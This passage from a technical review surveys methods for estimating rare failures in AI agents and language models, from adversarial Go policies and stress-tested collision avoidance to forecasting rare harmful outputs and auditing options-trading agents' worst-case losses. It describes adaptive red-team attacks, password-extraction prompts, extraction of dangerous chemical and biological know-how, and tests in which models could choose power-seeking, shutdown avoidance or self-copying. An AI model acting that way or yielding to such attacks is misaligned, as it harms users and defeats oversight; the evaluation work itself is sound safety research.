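The estimates also help developers choose which version of an agent to release. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 humanoid agents saved at different points in training. Random testing could not rank 36 of them because they never failed during the test, while guided testing picked one that was more than three times as reliable. Reliability rose and fell during training, so releasing the last version would have been a poor choice.

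### When the finished agent fails in a new way

Guided search assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to those of its earlier versions. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the failures look nothing alike. The assumption held well on their two tasks. They checked the estimates against random tests of 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes, which would have revealed a large error if the predictor had overlooked a common kind of failure. But falling over and hitting walls are basic lapses that an agent gradually learns to avoid, whereas it may learn a hidden tail-risk strategy late in training.

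Some learned strategies would still be easy to find this way. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, Qwen3-8B already caused harm in almost a third of hazardous CAPE-Bench episodes before training made it worse, so testers could probably have used its early record to find the right tasks.

A new kind of failure is harder to find. Suppose early versions of a driving agent crashed only on sharp bends, but the finished agent has also learned to save time by driving close to the wall on long straights. Sharp bends and long straights each make up 1% of tracks, and the agent crashes on 5% of both, so its true crash rate is one in 1,000. The predictor estimates the crash rate on sharp bends correctly but gives every other track, including the long straights, a one-in-a-million chance of a crash.

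Under the square-root rule, only 0.3% of test episodes would then use long straights, less than their natural share. A guided test of 1,000 episodes would have a 14% chance of including a crash on a straight, compared with 39% for a random test. Most guided tests would therefore give about half the true crash rate. The search for a single failure would do worse, because it always runs the track with the highest predicted risk and so would keep running bends.

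One safeguard is to run random tests alongside the guided ones and use the random estimate if the random tests find several failures. Uesato and colleagues note that this at most doubles the amount of testing compared with random testing alone. Their humanoid predictor also gave higher failure probabilities to starts unlike any in its training data. That helps when the new failure occurs from unfamiliar starts, but the long straights in this example would resemble the training data, so the predictor would rate them as safe.

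### The likeliest path to a near-collision

Uesato and colleagues chose only how each episode started. Many failures depend on a sequence of events, such as a pilot turning just as another aircraft descends. Adaptive stress testing trains a second learner to control these events, which engineers call disturbances, while the system under test responds as usual. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give this learner three kinds of reward:

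- At each step, it receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose.
- If the episode ends in failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the episode ends safely, it receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, such as how far apart two aircraft were at their closest.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among all paths that end in failure, the learner gets the highest reward for the most likely one. This matters because a failure is nearly always possible if the disturbances can be extreme enough. For example, an oncoming car can swerve too late for any driver to avoid it. The miss distance is a risk score that lets the learner improve before it has found any failure.

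Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of other aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. They defined a failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The learner controlled how the pilots flew when they weren't following the system's instructions.

The stress test found a failure in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. Random sampling found none in two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time. In one kind of three-aircraft failure, the system being tested gave all three pilots the same climb rate, so the aircraft came closer horizontally without separating vertically. The development team already knew of this rare problem and was working on it.

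The 18% figure is not a failure rate, because the learner chose the pilots' actions and the encounters began in positions likely to lead to a conflict. In each of the other 82 encounters, the search may have missed a failure, or there may have been none to find.

The researchers also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not. They found 28 such paths out of 27,000, and 39 when they searched for the reverse. ACAS X was safer overall, but it sometimes failed where TCAS succeeded because it warned later to avoid unnecessary alerts. An average failure rate would not have revealed this tradeoff.

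The reward gives every failure the same bonus, so the learner searches for the most likely failure rather than the most damaging one. An evaluator worried about very large losses would have to define failure as a loss above a high threshold, or search several thresholds separately.

### Cars tested in hostile traffic

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) combined a learned adversary with importance sampling. The adversary controlled the surrounding traffic, which mostly behaved like recorded drivers. At selected moments, it had one vehicle make a dangerous move, such as cutting in front of the car under test.

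Each time step has a ratio, the natural probability of the traffic's moves divided by their probability in the test, and an episode's weight is the product of these ratios. Multiplying hundreds of them could make the weights vary wildly, but if the traffic behaves naturally at most steps, most of the ratios are 1. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that such sparse changes greatly reduce the required test miles without biasing the result.

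The adversary also had to learn from very few crashes. In a simpler task, where the goal was only to cause crashes, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm made no progress. The new method learned successfully after discarding the 99.3% of time steps that were unlikely to be followed by a crash.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.32% of 400-metre drives among hostile traffic. After weighting, the estimate matched the rate in natural traffic, about one crash in 6.3 million drives. Estimating the rate to within 30% took an average of 91,000 drives in hostile traffic, compared with 190 million in natural traffic. The natural-traffic rate came from 234 million drives, which implies only about 37 crashes, so the comparison is good but not exact.

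The researchers also drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic to what the car perceived. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to reach the same precision, and calculated that testing with natural traffic would have required more than 20 million on each.

In one variant of the method, the adversary caused more and more crashes as training went on, which looked like progress, but the resulting test underestimated the true crash rate. An adversary can become very good at causing a few kinds of crash while hardly sampling the others. In theory, the weighted estimate is still right on average, but most tests of a practical length will underestimate the crash rate.

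### Go programs that lose to weak players

KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs to beat it. These adversaries could query KataGo's neural network but not see its weights. The search also used KataGo's training history, because the adversaries trained against early versions of KataGo before moving on to stronger ones.

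One adversary got the Go program KataGo to end games too soon when KataGo played without looking ahead. This adversary won 99.9% of games and was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. After the researchers blocked this attack, a second search produced an adversary that got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and miss that the ring was about to be captured. The second adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

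Even amateurs can beat these adversaries, which win by leading KataGo into positions it misjudges. Human experts have learned to do the same. This is not a hidden tail-risk strategy, because KataGo isn't taking a gamble, but it shows that an excellent average can reveal little about rare conditions. KataGo's failure probability may be close to zero against ordinary players and close to one against somebody who knows how to create these positions, so no single importance-sampling estimate covers both.

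*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three kinds of repair, each against new attacks. In the table, "search" is the number of positions the defended program examined per move.

| Repair | New attack | Search | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training on positions from known attacks, December 2023 | Gets the program to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
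| The same, with newer attacks added, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network | Ring with a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs helped. After nine rounds, the program usually beat every adversary it had trained against, and the attack that won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move won only 4% when it searched 4,096. But each defended program still often lost to a new version of the ring attack, even though a human player would find the differences between versions trivial. Adversaries usually needed much less compute than the programs they beat.

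*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network reduced successful attacks on its main weak point by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339, but a newly trained attacker found another weak point. Passing the old stress test shows only that a repaired agent can handle the old failures, so evaluators need to run the search again from the beginning.

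### Searches aimed at current agents

Recent work applies adaptive search to language models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that attacks which adapted to the model's replies worked far better than fixed ones. It also found that robustness improved and then worsened across successive versions, so evaluators can't assume that a new release is as safe as the last one. *Configurable multi-agent framework for scalable and realistic testing of llm-based agents* (2025) describes Neo, a system of agents that converse with the agent under test and vary the scenario based on its responses.

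A search that rewards only failure may keep returning variations of the same failure. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which looks for varied situations in which teams of agents perform badly. It doesn't need to train an adversary, so it takes much less compute than the searches used against KataGo. Variety is especially useful for finding a strategy learned late in training, because the search doesn't rely only on where earlier versions of the agent failed.

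A search may also return tasks that no agent could complete. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) addresses this with AIProbe, which gives each failed task to a separate planning program. If the planner finds a solution, the agent is at fault, and if there is none, the problem lies in the environment. This check would miss some cases of tail risk, since an agent can be at fault for attempting an impossible task when it should have stopped.

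### What the simulator leaves out

A search can test only the conditions that the simulator lets it vary. In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a learner that could change the weather found that dense fog disabled a car's perception and made the car stop mid-drive. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the surrounding traffic, two of six layers that engineers use to describe driving scenarios. They did not vary the weather, so their test could not have found the fog failure however long it ran.

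Omissions from a simulator can also make an agent look worse than it is. Lee and colleagues simulated perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed instructions after a fixed delay, and both simplifications probably hid some failures. But they also left out the early traffic alerts that ACAS X gives pilots. With those alerts, pilots would be less likely to make the sudden manoeuvres that caused some of the simulated failures.

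An estimated failure rate also depends on the simulator's probabilities for ordinary conditions, because the weights use them. If 2% of agent B's starts are dangerous instead of 1%, the 901 losses in the earlier example imply a rate of 0.19% instead of 0.10%. If someone notices that the 1% was wrong, the evaluator can correct the estimate by reweighting the existing episodes. But reweighting cannot correct for a condition that the simulator never produces, such as the sensor failure described earlier, because the test contains no episodes with that condition.

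## Estimating rare failures in language models

A driving simulator starts from settings for traffic and road layout, but a language model starts from a prompt, which can be any text. The model's output is also usually partly random, so a failure can be rare because few prompts cause it or because an ordinary prompt causes it only once in a million attempts. Importance sampling still works if an evaluator can find the dangerous prompts. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), Wu and Hilton found that it beat both random sampling and extrapolation from the model's internals on small models.

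Evaluators can estimate the probability of failures too rare to sample in two other ways. They can break the path to failure into a chain of more common events, or they can measure how close the model comes to failing and extrapolate.

### Splitting a rare event into common ones

An event with a probability of one in 10,000 needs about 10,000 random tests to appear once. Now suppose that it is the last of four stages, and that a tenth of the cases at each stage go on to the next. Its probability is still 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, but a sample of 1,000 cases at each stage will contain about 100 that reach the next one. With rising thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on up to the target L_K,

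P(severity ≥ L_K) = P(≥ L₁) × P(≥ L₂, given ≥ L₁) × … × P(≥ L_K, given ≥ L_K−1).

The difficulty is getting a fresh sample of cases that score above a threshold. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes the usual solution, adaptive multilevel splitting. This method discards the cases below the threshold, copies the rest, and makes small random changes to the copies, rejecting any change that takes a copy below the threshold. It is called adaptive because it sets each threshold from the scores in the current sample, so nobody has to guess the thresholds in advance.

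Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply this to models that an evaluator can prompt but not look inside. Their method, RareTrap, first generates prompts from random numbers, which gives every prompt a definite probability and makes small changes possible. Each prompt starts as 200 numbers drawn from a bell curve. A fixed formula turns these into 40 points in the space that a small language model, the surrogate, uses to represent tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The token nearest to each point goes into the prompt. The prompts are usually unreadable strings of symbols from several writing systems.

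The search then works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts, send them to the model under test, and score the severity of each response.
2. Set a threshold that the most severe 10% of responses reach, and keep the 100 prompts that produced them.
3. Make nine successive random changes to the numbers behind each of these prompts. If the new response falls below the threshold, count the previous prompt again instead. This brings the sample back to 1,000.
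4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 10% of the sample reaches the target severity.

An extra rule in step 3 makes changes towards unlikely numbers less likely to be accepted, so that the sample still represents the original prompts, restricted to those above the threshold. The estimated probability is

p₀^(m−1) × n_F/N,

where p₀ is the share of prompts kept at each level, m − 1 is the number of completed levels, and n_F is the number of responses in the final sample of N that reach the target. If p₀ is 0.1 and 40 of 200 final samples reach the target after three completed levels, the estimate is 0.1³ × 40/200 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000.

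One of the real runs estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at medium reasoning effort, would write at least 6,000 tokens. The successive thresholds were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and about 233 of the last 1,000 responses reached the target, which gave an estimate of 0.023%. The run took 3,700 responses, and the same number of random samples would have had a 42% chance of including none that long. If all the samples had been independent, the typical error would have been about 17%, but prompts descended from the same survivor resemble one another, so the real error is larger.

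### Random prompts and runaway responses

Eshra and colleagues tested two behaviours that waste computing power, writing at least 20,000 tokens and extreme repetition. To measure repetition, they calculated the shares of two-, three- and four-token sequences in a response that were distinct, multiplied the three shares, and subtracted the product from 1. A response counted as extremely repetitive if it scored at least 0.99. If the three shares are equal, that means at most about 22% of the sequences of each length are distinct.

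The table gives the estimated probabilities in percent. The first and third columns used a shared surrogate, Qwen3-0.6B, so they compare models on the same kind of prompt. In the second column, each model served as its own surrogate. A dash means there was no such test.

| Model | 20,000 tokens, shared surrogate | 20,000 tokens, own surrogate | Repetition, shared surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100 | 100 | 100 |
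| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5 | 99.5 | 44.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.0 | 35.0 | 22.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 9.0 | 1.9 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2 | – | 5.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8 | 30.5 | 6.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.6 | 0.39 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3 | – | – |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.93 | 54.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13 | – | 5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.034 | – | – |

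Many of the extreme responses contained a reason to stop. One from GPT-OSS-20B included the words "Wait, I'm stuck" twice and then continued for about 19,000 more tokens. One from Qwen3.5-9B repeatedly labelled an answer as final and then revised it, until it hit the length limit. In nearly every GPT-5.4 response that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used all the allowed tokens, so the user would have received no text.

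These percentages describe strings of random symbols, which people seldom type, and Eshra and colleagues say that the figures do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. The figures also depend heavily on how the strings are made. Nemotron-Nano-9B's result is 59 times higher with its own surrogate than with the shared one. When Eshra and colleagues doubled the prompt length to 80 tokens, the estimate for Qwen3-14B with the shared surrogate fell from 0.39% to 0.09%.

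An evaluator can use the figures to compare models on identical prompts and reuse the prompts that caused failures as test cases. To estimate a failure rate in deployment, the evaluator would need prompts like those users write. OpenAI's deployment simulation uses such prompts, but it measures rates directly, so it loses precision when a behaviour is very rare.

### How far to trust a splitting estimate

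Eshra and colleagues checked RareTrap against random sampling in four cases, with five runs of each. In all four, the average estimate was within the 95% confidence interval from random sampling. They don't claim the same accuracy for much rarer events, which they had no practical way to check.

Their own results suggest that single runs are noisy. The estimate for Nemotron-Nano-9B was 0.93% at 20,000 tokens but 1.5% at 100,000. Every response that reaches 100,000 tokens has already passed 20,000, so the true probability can't be higher at 100,000 for the same prompts. Either the difference is due to chance, or the two runs used different versions of the random formula. Related methods can be noisier still. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for one short prompt, random sampling gave a rare event a probability of 9 in 100,000. A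 method called twisted SMC gave an average of 15 in 100,000, and 7.5% of its runs returned zero.

Splitting also needs a severity score that rises before the failure happens. Response length works because a rambling answer of 600 tokens can be a step towards one that never ends. Agent B's return doesn't work because it is the same for every episode without the disaster, so it can't be used to select the episodes that came closer to one. RareTrap had a milder form of this problem in one test of Qwen3-14B, where the threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two successive levels. The run used 5,500 responses, and Eshra and colleagues give no estimate for it.

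### Extending a line through the highest scores

Splitting causes the failures it counts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that causing severe failures may be dangerous even during a test. The alternative is to score how close each input comes to causing a failure and extrapolate from the highest scores.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed this method at Anthropic. Let S(s) be the fraction of inputs with a risk score above s. The method assumes that for high scores

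log S(s) = a × s + b,

where a is negative. Suppose one input in 100 exceeds a score of 3, and one in 10,000 exceeds 5. In base-10 logarithms, log S falls from −2 to −4 as the score rises by 2, so a = −1 and b = 1. For a one-in-100-million input, log S is −8, and the equation gives a score of 9. An evaluator could make this forecast without testing 100 million inputs, but only if the line stays straight.

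The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which studies the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the highest score among a large number of inputs, m, approximately follows one of three types of distribution. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the chance that the highest score is at most s is

exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(s − μ)/β),

and μ and β set the distribution's position and width. When s is high, ε is small, so the chance of exceeding s, which is 1 − exp(−ε), is almost exactly ε. Its logarithm is −(s − μ)/β, a straight line. The highest of m inputs exceeds a very high score about m times as often as a single input does. For a single input, log S is therefore the same line lowered by log m.

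Extreme-value theory doesn't guarantee that the Gumbel type is the right one. Jones and colleagues chose it by analogy with the scaling laws of language-model training, in which the logarithm of a model's prediction error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. They treat drawing more prompts as a kind of optimisation that might follow the same pattern.

Their risk score starts from the probability p that a prompt produces the unwanted answer. A single response either contains that answer or doesn't, but p can be one in a million and still be informative. The score is

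−log(−log p),

with natural logarithms. It rises with p and has no upper limit, so a straight line can continue upwards without ever predicting a probability above 1.

Suppose the top 1% of prompts each have a probability p of at least one in a million of producing the bad answer, and the top 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. The scores for these probabilities are −2.63 and −2.22, so each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.41 to the score. The top 0.001% should then begin at −1.41, where p is 1.7%. In a deployment of 100,000 prompts, the most dangerous one would produce the bad answer about once in 60 attempts, but testing 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly have produced no bad answers.

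Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. They use it to forecast the highest p among the deployment prompts and the share of prompts with a p above a chosen level. They also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n) for n prompts. This chance can be high even when each p is tiny. For example, it is 63% for 100,000 prompts that each have a p of one in 100,000.

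### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test measured whether models would reveal how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, another model wrote 100,000 prompts intended to extract the information. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from as few as 100 of these prompts and compared the forecasts with results from much larger sets. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all from 2024.

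A second test covered misaligned actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down, or copy itself elsewhere. The test varied the developer instructions across 100,000 prompts, which told the model, for example, to act as a sales or medical assistant.

The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

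| Forecast | Line through top scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances, highest p | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous substances, share of prompts above a set p | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous substances, chance of any bad answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions, highest p | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions, share of prompts above a p of 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The line did better throughout, but its average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have missed by more than a factor of 100 on average. The line was too low in 34% of cases and the bell curve in 72%. Underestimates are worse than overestimates here because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

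The error for misaligned actions is small partly because many of those questions already had a high p in the test set, which leaves little to forecast. On questions where no tested instructions had raised p above 50%, the error in the highest p rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the bell curve.

For most of the dangerous-substance tests, p was the probability of one exact sentence, which the researchers could calculate from the model's output probabilities without generating any text. A real answer could be worded in many ways, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote 100 to 500 responses per prompt, and they counted the responses containing a key term. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, and they correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

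The deployments in these tests were at most 1,000 times larger than the test sets, whereas a popular model handles billions of prompts. The test and deployment prompts also came from the same source, which would not be true if an attacker adapted their prompts after each refusal. Hilton (2025) argues in *Low probability estimation* that rare failures can become much more likely when the inputs change.

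### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the same forecast on real user prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic. They based the risk score on the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. They tested six Qwen3 models and five Gemma 3 models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

The forecast was too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the highest actual probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were no more predictable than smaller ones. However, each forecast used only 44 prompts and may not have been too low at every deployment size.

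To explain such errors, Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error (the forecast score minus the highest actual score) into three main parts:

error ≈ noise + curvature − missing kinds of input.

The noise comes from using a small sample to place the line. To draw the line, the evaluator assigns each score a rarity, treating the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event. But the highest score in a random sample is sometimes far rarer than that, and its average rarity on the logarithmic scale that the line uses is closer to one in 1,780. The scores therefore seem to rise faster with rarity than they do, and the forecast tends to be too high. Apart from a scaling factor, this noise has the same distribution for every model. A different way of assigning rarities can remove the bias but not the variation.

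Curvature means the true tail isn't straight. In the earlier example, one-in-100 and one-in-10,000 inputs had scores of 3 and 5, so the line predicts a score of 7 for a one-in-a-million input. That prediction is too high if the true score is 6 and too low if it is 10. More test data may not reveal the bend if it lies beyond the highest tested score.

The third part arises when deployment includes a rare and dangerous kind of input that the test missed. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 uses an unusually effective attack. A test of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing no such prompt, but a deployment of a million will contain about 200. If the test contains none, the fitted line describes only the ordinary prompts, so the forecast can be far too low. The guided search that concentrated on sharp bends and missed the crashes on long straights would fail for a similar reason.

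*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier version of the paper, stressed that the forecast is usually too high, which is the safer direction, unless the test misses a rare kind of failure. The toxic-prompt results show that this exception can matter in practice. But when Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, the forecast was too high on average for four of five other measures, including response length and a toxicity rating. They suspect that three of these measures have a ceiling and that the straight line continues past it.

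### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model itself, because a better forecasting formula won't help if common prompts reveal little about how the model handles rare ones. Their training method repeatedly splits a large collection of inputs into a small test set and a large stand-in for deployment. It fits the line to the test set, forecasts the highest deployment scores, and adjusts the model to reduce the squared forecast errors.

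A model can meet this goal by becoming more dangerous, because raising the scores in the test set also corrects a forecast that is too low. To discourage this, the method ignores any part of an adjustment that would directly raise an input's risk score.

The first experiment was a password game with Qwen3-0.6B. The model's instructions contained a secret password, and each prompt tried to extract it. Most prompts were moderately effective, but about one in 300 was an attack that a search algorithm had optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Schwarzer and Niekum trained on 33 passwords and tested on seven others.

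In the second experiment, an agent on an eight-by-eight grid had to reach a goal without stepping on traps. Only about one layout in 650 had any traps, and those layouts had many. The risk score was the agent's regret, meaning how far its expected return fell short of the best possible. Each test set had 96 layouts, and each deployment set had 1,920.

The table shows the factor by which each method reduced the squared forecast error. Calibration uses past errors to correct the forecast without changing the model.

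| Method | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Training for predictability | about 60 | 14 |
| The same, plus calibration | about 75 | 52 |
| Training to reduce risk directly | below 6 | 15 |
| The same, plus calibration | below 6 | 26 |
| Calibration only | below 6 | 6 |

Squaring the errors makes the improvement look larger than it is. In the password game, the average squared error fell from 3.08 to 0.07 squared orders of magnitude. After taking square roots, this means a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 57 before the improvement and 1.8 after it. That is still a useful gain, because a developer can add a safety margin for a 1.8-fold error much more easily than for a 57-fold one.

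The gridworld result is weaker evidence for the new method. Ordinary training for higher return improved the forecast just as much, and the new method improved it more only after calibration. The new method did raise the average return by 27%, compared with 18% for ordinary training.

Early attempts with toxic prompts failed in a different way. The forecasts improved, but the models stopped giving usable replies, and most of the responses the researchers checked consisted of asterisks. A penalty meant to keep the models close to their original behaviour had acted at the wrong point in the response. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count these runs as evidence for the method.

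A later, gentler version limits how far the risk scores can move. It reduced the squared error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2, and the models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. The forecast improved for 33 of the 40 groups of prompts held back for testing.

### Is a predictable agent a safer one?

A model can become more predictable but less safe, or the reverse. In an early run of the password game without the safeguard against raising risk scores, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Adding the safeguard to the same early setup greatly reduced the leak probability but made the forecast worse. Only the later setup, which split the prompts again at every step, improved both.

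Where predictability did come with lower risk, direct safety training often reduced it by as much. Both methods lowered the highest leak probability in the password game by about 40 orders of magnitude. A model might learn to leak the password later in its reply, where the risk score would miss it, so Schwarzer and Niekum also searched 8,064 full responses from each version of Qwen3-4B. The original model leaked the password in 388 responses, and neither trained version leaked it.

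Predictability gives operators a better basis for deciding how widely to use a model. Suppose the line in the earlier example is reliable, and a score above 7 would be unacceptable. One input in a million scores above 7, so an operator who can accept a 1% chance of such a score could run the model on about 10,000 inputs. A second model might have lower scores on every tested input but an unpredictable tail. It might be safer, but the operator would have no sound way to limit how many inputs to run it on.

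This benefit extends only to kinds of input that the developer can supply during training. The optimised attacks and the trap-filled layouts were rare in the small test sets, but the training data contained many of both. Schwarzer and Niekum also drew all the test prompts from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others. Before training, the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases. Training cut the squared error by a factor of about 59, but it used examples of the harsher attacks, so the result doesn't show that the forecast would be accurate for an attack nobody had thought of.

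Forecasts of this kind work when an agent's behaviour varies enough between inputs that a few bring it unusually close to failing. The coding agent that never checks for a backup skips the check with probability close to 1 on every task, so a risk score based on that probability has no tail to extrapolate. If the score instead measures the resulting harm, it is zero on every task where a backup exists, and extrapolating from those zeros gives a forecast of no harm at any scale.

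## Inspecting what an agent does and what it stands to lose

If a coding agent never checks for a backup before deleting data, an evaluator can see the risk in its commands even when its scores don't show it. With each deletion, the owner could permanently lose whatever the agent deleted. The evaluator can calculate this potential loss before it occurs and without knowing how likely it is.

Options trading shows the method clearly, because an option contract fixes what each side owes at every possible price.

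### The protective half of a trade

An agent that expects a share to stay above $100 can bet on this with a bull put spread, which combines two put options that expire on the same date. The agent sells a put at $100, which obliges it to buy the share for $100 if the put's owner wants to sell. It also buys a put at $95, which lets it sell the share for $95 however far the price has fallen. In an example from Wang and Saxena, the agent receives $1 more per share for the first put than it pays for the second, and each contract covers 100 shares.

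If the share ends at $100 or more, nobody uses either put and the agent keeps its $100. Each dollar below $100 reduces the agent's result by $100. The protective put offsets any further losses below $95, so the agent can lose at most (5 − 1) × 100 = $400. Without that put, the agent would lose (100 − 1) × 100 = $9,900 if the share became worthless.

| Share price at expiry | With the protective put | Without it |
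|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | +$100 | +$100 |
| $97 | −$200 | −$200 |
| $95 | −$400 | −$400 |
| $80 | −$400 | −$1,900 |
| $50 | −$400 | −$4,900 |
| $0 | −$400 | −$9,900 |

This comparison assumes that the agent receives $1 per share either way. In practice, leaving out the protective put also saves its price. If that put costs $0.40 per share, the unprotected agent receives $1.40 and makes a profit at any price above $98.60, while the protected agent needs a price above $99. The unprotected trade therefore makes a profit more often, and it does better than the protected one whenever the share ends above $94.60. In a test where the share never ends below $95, the unprotected version would do better on every trade.

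A check on the direction or size of the trade would not catch the difference, because both versions make the same bet with the same number of contracts. Losses can be even larger with call options, which oblige the seller to supply shares at a fixed price. An agent that sells a call without owning the shares or a protective call can lose an unlimited amount, because there is no cap on how high a share price can rise. Wang and Saxena cite a fund that sold unprotected options on natural gas. In 2018, after the gas price jumped 18%, the fund told about 290 clients that their money was gone and that they might owe more.

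### What options-trading systems could lose

In a survey published in October 2026, Wang and Saxena examined 26 systems that let language models trade options or advise on trades. They used code and documentation to find which orders each system could place, then worked out the worst loss those orders allowed. The table counts the systems by type. "Shares" means the worst case is having to buy or sell shares at the agreed price, and "premium" means the system can lose only what it paid for its options.

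| Type of system | Unlimited | Shares | Premium | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers' own interfaces for agents | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Open-source projects, 20 or more stars on GitHub | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Open-source projects, fewer stars | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Academic systems | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 13 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

The six systems in the last column only give advice or reject trades that other software proposes. The "shares" column includes some large losses. For example, an agent may sell a put and set aside enough cash to buy the shares. It can then pay for them, but it would still lose $9,900 if the share in the earlier example became worthless. An evaluator needs to know both that the loss is limited and how large it could be.

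Of the 22 systems that can place orders, only four compute an order's maximum loss before placing it and block the order if that loss exceeds a limit. Ten enforce some limit in software outside the language model, but mostly on order size. A limit of one contract would still let an agent sell one unprotected call, and four of the 13 systems exposed to unlimited losses have a limit of this kind.

Human approval doesn't solve the problem either. Three systems require a person to approve every order, and all three can still be exposed to unlimited losses. When a spread has lost its protective half, the person approving it sees what looks like a routine order that brings in money.

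Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers compute the worst loss for the whole order and for each option in it separately. Even a correct spread can leave the agent temporarily unprotected if the market fills only the order to sell, or if the agent later closes the protective half before the other half.

An agent's exposure may depend on its broker as well as its code. Two of the open-source projects accept orders to sell options without checking for protection, so the worst loss depends on what the broker permits. The same program could have a limited loss with one account and an unlimited loss with another.

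These counts describe what documented designs allow and aren't evidence that any agent has placed such an order. They could also miss safeguards that a company built but never documented. Wang and Saxena chose the nine less popular projects for their variety, so the share with unlimited losses, 13 of 26, can't be generalized to all such systems. In the other three groups, which include every qualifying system they found, the figure is 11 of 17.

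### How eight models traded

*LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) records what agents built on eight language models did with market data from 2025. In one task, the agents held shares for a year and used options to protect them or earn extra income. In another, they traded around the earnings announcements of 24 companies. In the third, they traded options on a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and had to close every position by the end of the day.

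The agents mostly paid to open their options positions. In the earnings task, they made a net payment at the start in 85% of 755 cases and collected a net receipt in only 10%. The most common choice, in 320 cases, was a bear put spread, which profits if the share price falls and can lose only what the agent paid for it.

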